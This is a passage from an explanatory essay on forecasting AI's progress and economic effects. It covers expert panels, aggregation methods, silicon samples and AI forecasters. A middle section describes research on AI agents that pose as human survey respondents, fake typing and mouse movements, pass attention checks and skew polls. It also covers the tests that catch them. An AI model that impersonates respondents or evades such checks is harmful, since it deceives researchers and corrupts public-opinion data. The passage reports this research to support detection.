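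Hanson accepts this as advice for a manager but not for public institutions, because whoever certifies the elite could favour insiders. A reader of the essay added that organisers need an open contest to find the best 2 percent. Another reader pointed out that Mellers and Tetlock founded Good Judgment, which sells forecasts, so they have a financial interest in the result.

For AI, the main doubt is whether the elite contains the right people. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. On AI questions in the 2022 tournament, they did worse than the experts, though they did better on climate technology. A good record in geopolitics doesn't show that someone can tell when a slow-moving subject has sped up. AI researchers aren't an obvious replacement. Grace and colleagues say they know of no unusual forecasting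 skill among their participants, though the participants' familiarity with the technology puts them among those best placed to make an informed guess.

A track record on AI questions would be better evidence than either. Many AI benchmarks now change within months, so an organiser could pose 100 short-term questions in a year. The questions should cover several subjects, such as revenue, regulation and chip supply, so that one surprise doesn't decide the ranking. Success on these questions might not carry over to forecasts for 2050.

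Selecting forecasters by score may also pick AI systems. *AIA Forecaster* describes an AI system whose performance on ForecastBench's questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, and *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports that AI has been outperforming humans at geopolitical forecasting.

Neither weighting nor selection can fix an error that everyone shares, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. If a few people are right, weights can help, but only if their track records stand out. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a more direct way to find such people, the contribution score, which compares the crowd's accuracy with and without a given person. Suppose 19 equally skilled forecasters rely on the same information and say 20 percent, while a twentieth has different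 information and says 60 percent. If the event happens, including the twentieth improves the crowd's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.61, while including any one of the others makes it very slightly worse. If the event doesn't happen, including the twentieth makes the score worse, so contribution scores need many questions too.

### Pushing the average away from 50 percent

Averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50 percent. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* attributes this partly to random error. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so errors near either end tend to pull the average, but not the median, towards the middle.

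The second cause is that forecasters know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Someone who has seen one flip land heads should give the next flip a two-thirds chance of heads. If two people saw the same flip, their average forecast of two-thirds is correct. If they saw different flips that both landed heads, the correct forecast is three-quarters, but their average is still two-thirds.

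Extremising makes up for this by multiplying the average log odds by a factor *d* greater than 1:

$$\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = d \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

In the coin example, *d* should be 1 if the two people saw the same flip and about 1.58 if they saw different ones.

The method usually helps a little. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a *d* of 1.55 lowered the Brier score of the average log odds from 0.116 to 0.111. Pushing forecasts away from 36 percent, the share of those questions that resolved yes, instead of 50 percent lowered the score further, to 0.106. Both results depend on hindsight, because the *d* in the first and the 36 percent in the second were worked out after the questions had resolved.

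There is less reason to extremise forecasts about AI because many forecasters read the same news and start from the same figures. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) notes that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, because each member already uses most of what the others know.

Extremising also makes a shared error worse, because it pushes a crowd further in the direction it already leans. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) applies ratios from geopolitical tournaments to AI and argues that ten varied essays all giving about 20 percent could justify an estimate of 10 or even 7 percent. Extremising with a *d* of 1.5 would have lowered the LEAP experts' median for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 from 20 percent to 11 percent, about a year before an AI solution appeared.

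To correct a bias that forecasters share, an organiser has to measure it. If events that a panel had given a 20 percent chance happened 40 percent of the time, the organiser could treat the panel's next 20 percent forecast as 40 percent. The tournament researchers used this kind of recalibration, which can in principle move a forecast outside the range of individual answers, toward the truth. AI forecasts would need separate corrections by subject, since Metaculus users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power. The questions would also need fixed resolution dates, so that early surprises don't distort the record.

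### Asking people to predict the others' answers

The "surprisingly popular" method is designed to find a minority that knows something the majority doesn't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, illustrate it by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because the city is large and famous, but the few who know the capital is Harrisburg say no.

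The organiser also asks everyone to predict what share of people will say yes. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. If people predict 75 percent on average and only 60 percent say yes, then "no" is more popular than expected, and the method chooses it. In general, it chooses yes only if

$$\text{actual share saying yes} > \text{average predicted share saying yes}$$

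Prelec and colleagues tested this method on 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge.

The artworks are the closest parallel to forecasts about AI. Art professionals judged whether each work was worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of being right, but the majority was right only 10 percent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once per person. Under the surprisingly popular method, only about 25 percent of the votes were enough to classify a work as expensive.

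Forecasters who all start from the same base rate may make a similar mistake. A quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 at 50 percent or more. If the panel had expected only 15 percent of its members to do so, the method would have favored the optimistic quarter's answer. LEAP didn't collect those predictions, but it has asked members to predict how a future panel will vote, so asking how the current panel is answering would be a small addition.

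This method can therefore correct an error that nearly everyone makes. Weighting by track record can do so only if the few who are right have good records. But the method works only if somebody has the missing information. All 490 items had answers that already existed, whereas nobody knows next year's events, and Prelec and colleagues accept that the method will fail if the available evidence is misleading. The method also picks an answer instead of giving a probability. People could try to manipulate it by predicting low support for the answer they want to win, though organisers can discourage this by rewarding accurate predictions.

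### Five groups forecast the economy

If a panel's makeup strongly affected its forecasts, people in different professions should disagree. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked five groups about the American economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

| Group | Where the researchers found them | Final sample | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Research databases, conferences, leading departments, lists of famous economists | 69 | 83% |
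| AI industry staff | Developers of leading models and well-funded start-ups | 27 | 70% |
| AI policy researchers | American think tanks | 25 | 71% |
| Superforecasters | The researchers' existing contacts | 38 | about 95% |
| Public | CloudResearch Connect, an online participant pool | 401 | 52% |

Apparently, 36 of the 38 superforecasters were men. Half of the policy researchers were under 35, compared with at most 11 percent of the superforecasters.

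The survey took eight hours on average. Experts received $100 an hour, superforecasters $60 an hour, and members of the public $30 or $40 in total. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 3 percent finished it, compared with 70 percent of the superforecasters and 29 percent of the public. The researchers then removed 26 experts who didn't meet their criteria.

The five groups gave similar forecasts, with much more disagreement within groups than between them. The table combines the two AI groups, as Karger and colleagues do in most of their results. It shows median forecasts of annual economic growth, first overall and then assuming "rapid" AI progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

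| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if rapid | 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

For 2025 to 2029, the groups' median growth forecasts differed by 0.1 points, while the middle half of economists' forecasts ranged from 2 to 3 percent. Assuming rapid AI progress, the medians differed by 0.4 points, while the middle half of economists' forecasts spanned 1.6 points. Economists also disagreed widely about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress less than a 17 percent chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. The groups' averages were much closer, at 39 percent for economists, 41 for the public and 45 for superforecasters. Profession mattered much only in forecasts for the more distant future that assumed rapid progress,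 where AI experts expected nearly 2 points more growth than economists.

Replacing one group with another would therefore have changed the near-term forecasts very little. But all five groups could have agreed on a wrong answer because they saw the same information. Historical data appeared prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues suggest it may have anchored the forecasts. The survey also told participants how LEAP's experts had divided their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress.

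### What weighting changed

So far the researchers have weighted only the economists, but they plan to weight the other experts and the public too. People with more than 20 years of experience made up 57 percent of the economists invited but 26 percent of those who took part. North Americans made up 55 percent of those invited and 35 percent of participants. The researchers raked on experience and continent, which gave some participants nearly 13 times as much weight as others.

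| Economists' median forecast | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–29 and 2045–49 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth if rapid, 2025–29 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth if rapid, 2045–49 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Participation if rapid, 2030 | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Participation if rapid, 2050 | 58.0% | 55.0% |

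Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. Karger and colleagues describe the effects of weighting as minimal in one place and, for participation, as moderate to large in another. The second description is fairer, because weighting changed the forecast fall in participation by 2050 from 4 points to 7, starting from 62 percent in February 2026. The paper's headline estimate that AI would eliminate about 10 million jobs in the rapid case comes from the weighted figures. Still, the 3-point difference is small compared with the economists' own uncertainty about participation, which ran from about 45 to 65 percent in that case.

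The weights made the growth forecasts more cautious and the participation forecasts more dramatic. They moved the results closer to the invited economists' views, but nobody will know for years whether the weighted forecasts are more accurate.

The makeup of the survey panel mattered far more for policy questions than for predictions. Only 13.7 percent of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57.1 percent of the public, though the two groups' economic forecasts differed only modestly.

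### What a broader crowd could still add

Another thousand Americans who follow AI news would probably add little to a forecast, but people who know how AI is spreading in places and jobs that forecasters rarely see might add more. Karger and colleagues' survey concerned only the United States, and about 2 percent of the participating economists were in Asia. That may not matter for forecasts of American growth, but for a forecast of AI's effect on work worldwide, the panel would lack people who know, for example, why a clinic in Lagos has stopped using a diagnostic program or how a court in São Paulo treats contracts drafted by AI.

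Some indirect evidence suggests that such knowledge would be useful. When economists explained why powerful AI might raise growth only modestly, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029. About 84 percent came from each person's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about what would happen at a given pace of AI progress, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about the pace itself. Participants may have understood "rapid" differently, which would make the 16 percent too high. Even so, facts about how employers, courts and regulators respond to AI seem more likely to settle the economists' disagreement than another forecast of test scores.

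People also don't need to be excellent forecasters to help. On Metaculus, some users with poor individual scores improve the crowd forecast, while some with good scores make it worse. This supports the idea that different information is valuable, but it doesn't show that people from other countries have it. An organiser could test this by recruiting 50 people in each of several countries, asking them and an existing panel about local adoption over the next year, and calculating everyone's contribution scores.

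The case for letting more people choose the questions rests on argument alone. Accuracy scores don't measure whether a panel is forecasting the right things. Karger and colleagues chose six US policies to ask about, but a taxi driver in Jakarta might care more about what happens to informal work. Organisers could take questions and evidence from anyone, then let people with good records of forecasting AI set the probabilities.

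## Can AI-generated answers stand in for missing participants?

Reaching people who ignore every invitation is slow and expensive. A cheaper proposal is to have a language model answer for them. A researcher gives the model a persona, such as a woman in her thirties with a degree, then asks it a survey question and records its answer. Repeating this for hundreds of personas produces a "silicon sample", which can fill a gap in a human sample or replace it.

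Argyle and colleagues reported the best-known early success in 2023. According to *Generative AI for climate governance and acceptability-constrained policy design*, they showed that models given personas could mimic the average survey answers of American subpopulations. But their task was to predict votes, which is fairly easy for a model that knows a person's party. Santurkar and colleagues' tests the same year covered far more subjects, and personas helped only modestly. *Simulating Public Opinion* attributes this to personas that contained only demographic traits, and adds moral and political attitudes to them. However, researchers seldom know the attitudes of people who never took part.

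### Too many typical people

Even if a simulated group has the right average, its members may be too alike. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys under a new persona each time. Of the personas over 65, 94.3 percent said they owned their home. None of the personas under 30 did, although some Americans that young are homeowners.

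*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) disputes the usual method's assumption that each reply is a random draw from the group's opinions. If 60 percent of a group support a policy and the model gives the most likely answer every time, 100 simulated members will all support it. Asking the model to estimate the percentage works better. That may be enough if only the overall percentage is needed, but it doesn't show how one person's answers to different questions are related.

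Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether simulated people resemble real ones on 100 questions from two American surveys, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. For each real respondent, they found the simulated one with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for distances between real respondents. A score of 1 means the simulated sample is as good as another human sample, and higher scores are worse.

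| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, adjusted to the real totals for each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Random draws from the real totals for each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Random draws that also preserve links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |

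Drawing each answer at random from that question's totals can create incoherent people, such as someone who calls religion unimportant but reports praying daily. The random draws still came closer to the real respondents than the unadjusted models did. This comparison favours the draws, because Kumagae and Kaneko based them on the same respondents they used for scoring. The method also requires already having the human answers.

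The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B produced simulated people whose answers clustered too tightly around typical combinations. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3.5-9B also produced combinations unusually far from any real respondent's. Generating more simulated people improved the scores only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey. If the trend continued, they would need at least 500,000 to reach 1.

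Changing the models' randomness setting moved the score by at most 0.033. Showing a model all of a persona's earlier answers, instead of up to three, improved the score in every case. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 usually did better than smaller ones. But no setting did as well as the random draws that preserve links between questions. Kumagae and Kaneko mixed several wordings of the prompt, so these results don't show how much wording matters. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier studies in which simulated answers shifted with the prompt and over time.

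### Groups the model knows least about

Errors also vary between groups. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), Tan and colleagues found that simulated answers were much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44 in Singapore than for some other groups. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compared simulated patients with 99 real people and found that accuracy varied with the type of question and how the researchers defined the groups.

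A model learns about a group from what its members write, what others write about them, and published surveys. A group that rarely joins panels may be scarce in all three. Adjusting the simulated answers to match real totals, as Kumagae and Kaneko did, does not help here, because a researcher who had reliable totals for the group would not need the simulated answers. The error is also hardest to measure for such groups, and Kumagae and Kaneko tested only groups with at least 100 real respondents.

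Simulated answers also can't replace those of group members who didn't take part. In the earlier example, the women who took part averaged 48 and women in general averaged 40. A model that learned about women from such surveys would estimate an average of about 48 for the missing women too. A model could imitate Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to answer one survey but published his objections to AI at length. It would have much less evidence about an AI researcher who deleted the invitation and never wrote about the subject.

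Simulated respondents can still be useful before a survey begins. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a review, suggests using them to spot badly worded questions but says they cannot replace human samples for measuring differences between groups.

### Using people to correct the model

A safer design keeps a human sample and uses it to measure the model's error. This is prediction-powered inference. It needs a large file, such as census records, that lists people's traits but not their answers, and a smaller survey that has both. The AI predicts an answer for everyone in each. The estimate is then

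$$\text{estimate} = \bar{f}_{\text{file}} + \bigl(\bar{Y}_{\text{survey}} - \bar{f}_{\text{survey}}\bigr)$$

The first term is the AI's average prediction for people in the large file. In the brackets, $\bar{Y}_{\text{survey}}$ is the average real answer of the *n* people in the survey, and $\bar{f}_{\text{survey}}$ is the average prediction for those same people. Their difference is the predictions' average error.

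Suppose a company wants to know what share of adults prefer the longer of two replies. The AI's predictions for 100,000 people in a census file average 70 percent. In a random sample of 400 adults, 48 percent prefer the longer reply, but the AI's predictions for those same adults average 69 percent. The corrected estimate is 70 + (48 − 69) = 49 percent, which removes the AI's 21-point overestimate. The predictions still help, because the difference between 70 and 69 suggests that the sample included slightly too few people of the kind who like long replies.

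The gain is in precision. If well-scaled predictions explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in people's answers, and the large file is big enough to add almost no noise, the effective sample size is about

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1-R^2}$$

With an $R^2$ of 0.10, the 400 adults give about as precise an estimate as 444 would without AI predictions. Poor predictions can add noise, so *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every prediction by a number chosen according to prediction quality. When that number is zero, the method ignores the AI and returns the plain survey average.

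Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, using a census file of more than three million people. They compared language models with conventional statistical models trained on real survey answers. The table shows the average gain in effective sample size.

| Survey | Trained on earlier years | Trained on the same year | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health (46 questions) | 12.2% | 9.8% | 2.6% |
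| Opinions (37 questions) | 7.5% | 6.5% | 2.8% |

In the opinion survey of 3,544 people, the best language model added about as much information as 100 extra interviews. Language models are more competitive on new questions, which have few past answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini predicted people's self-rated health about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers.

None of this corrects selection bias. The AI's error cancels only if the survey and the large file represent the same population. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 62 percent of participants preferred the longer reply, compared with 48 percent of the population. If the AI predicts 70 percent for everyone, the corrected estimate is 70 + (62 − 70) = 62 percent, which is still 14 points too high.

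An AI that correctly predicted the difference between heavy chatbot users and everyone else would remove this bias, much as weighting does. But in the harder version of the example, where people who enjoyed reading chatbot replies were more likely to take part, weighting left the estimate at 64 percent. Adding AI predictions based on the same traits would not change the estimate, because people who enjoy reading the replies can't be identified from those traits. Wei and Zhu likewise say that the method doesn't correct for nonresponse that the survey's weights don't account for.

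### AI-written answers and false identities

Prediction-powered inference also assumes the answers in the human sample come from people. Westwood's agent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model, simulated mouse movements and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of survey questions meant to catch inattentive people. It usually declined when a question asked for something few people can do, such as writing a program in Fortran.

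Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. These numbers are small because the polls were close. A two-point lead among 1,600 people is 32 people, so 33 false supporters of the other candidate would overturn it, whether an AI or a person invented them.

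Passing a survey's checks is easier than getting into a panel. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood didn't test whether an agent could build a credible account and escape a panel company's monitoring. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They also distinguish using an agent from asking a chatbot for help with an answer, which is much easier.

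*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful estimates of how common AI respondents are. The researchers tried 12 tests on AI agents and on people they watched in person, then kept the five that flagged many agents and few people. One checked for unnatural typing, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only a program would read.

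| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Some failures may come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so these figures aren't direct counts of AI agents. The tests could also miss agents designed to beat them. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that avoided detection, but it cost $6.23 to run per survey, while participants earned $1. Running costs may fall, so this financial deterrent could be temporary.

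Other estimates vary widely because they measure different things. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a Prolific-funded study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for any help from a language model and found it in under 10 percent of responses on Prolific and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk, but they found no agents. Asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the answers.

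*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors did little better than guessing at catching AI agents with full personas. Combining clues from how respondents behaved raised the detection score by 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For now, a video test is better at separating people from agents. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed such a test, compared with only 17 percent of agents.

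Surveys that anyone can join through a public link are more exposed to AI-written responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a specialist survey that expected about 60 responses and received 32 in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

Many false respondents are people, not bots. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk accounts that claimed to be American and had a record of poor answers. When shown pictures of common objects, 96 percent of these respondents used the Indian English name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, also reports that Litman found people buying and selling worker accounts on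 Facebook.

False identities undermine quotas and weights, which usually rely on what people report about themselves. Westwood drew the agent's personas in proportion to census figures, so they would fit demographic quotas well. Weighting by party wouldn't expose them either. When Westwood instructed the agent to favour Republicans, about a quarter of its personas called themselves Republicans, but 97.3 percent backed the party's candidate for 2028.

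Weighting can also increase the error caused by people who lie about their traits. People who want to qualify for more surveys have a reason to claim whatever trait is scarce. If 40 of the 200 people listed as women in the earlier pool of 1,000 had falsely claimed to be women, they would make up 4 percent of the pool but, with a weight of 2.5 each, 10 percent of the weighted result.

Removing suspect responses can help. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Recruiting from a random list of addresses prevents most false identities, but it doesn't stop a real participant from pasting in a chatbot's answers. Projects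 that collect human feedback face the same risk, since a rater can let a chatbot choose between two replies.

### AI forecasters

A forecast doesn't have to represent anyone's views, so an AI can replace missing forecasters if it is accurate enough. Early claims of such accuracy were often wrong. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests from 2024 that used events the model had already learned about in training, or let it find articles published after the outcome. ForecastBench avoids both problems by using questions about events that haven't happened yet.

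In the summer of 2024, the public's median forecast on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.121, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.122. Superforecasters did better, at 0.096. (*AIA Forecaster*'s figures differ because Brier scores depend on the questions.) A year later, the public had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026, the institute concluded that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters.

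The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that this comparison relies on extrapolation, because superforecasters last answered ForecastBench's questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that on questions taken from prediction markets, superforecasters scored about 0.039 and the best AI 0.059. Good Judgment has a commercial stake in the dispute.

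Metaculus provides a cleaner test because it compares AI programs with professional forecasters on the same questions at the same time. The table shows the average score per question for a team of the best programs relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Contest | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
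| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson notes that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Still, the best four of the ten professionals each beat every individual program. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but a year later judged that they were close.

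An AI adds less to a human crowd when the two make the same mistakes. If they are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their answers cuts the expected squared error by 25 percent. At a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only 5 percent.

On some of ForecastBench's questions, the AI forecasts depend directly on human ones. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. AI systems receive the current price for the market questions, so they can score well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters on the leaderboard did worse than the price and none reliably beat it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from a forecasting company, reaches a similar conclusion about leading models. It also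 finds that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information beyond the price as the models did in the one round with human data.

A system built for forecasting can do better. The one in *AIA Forecaster* runs several AI agents that search the news separately, then has another agent investigate where they disagree. On 1,610 market questions, it was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone, so the two can't have made identical errors.

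The evidence on whether AI forecasters share errors is less direct. Repeated runs of the same system often disagree, for example because one run misses an important article, and averaging them removes much of that noise. Language models also tend to hedge, giving an event perhaps 60 percent when 85 would be more accurate. Averaging more forecasts doesn't remove this shared error, but extremising, which moves the average further from 50 percent, can correct it.

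Errors in forecasts about AI itself may be harder to correct, because models learn from much of the same writing that human forecasters read, including forecasts of AI progress that proved too low. ForecastBench's questions range from stock prices to chess ratings, so matching superforecasters there doesn't show that an AI would have predicted recent AI progress more accurately than people did.
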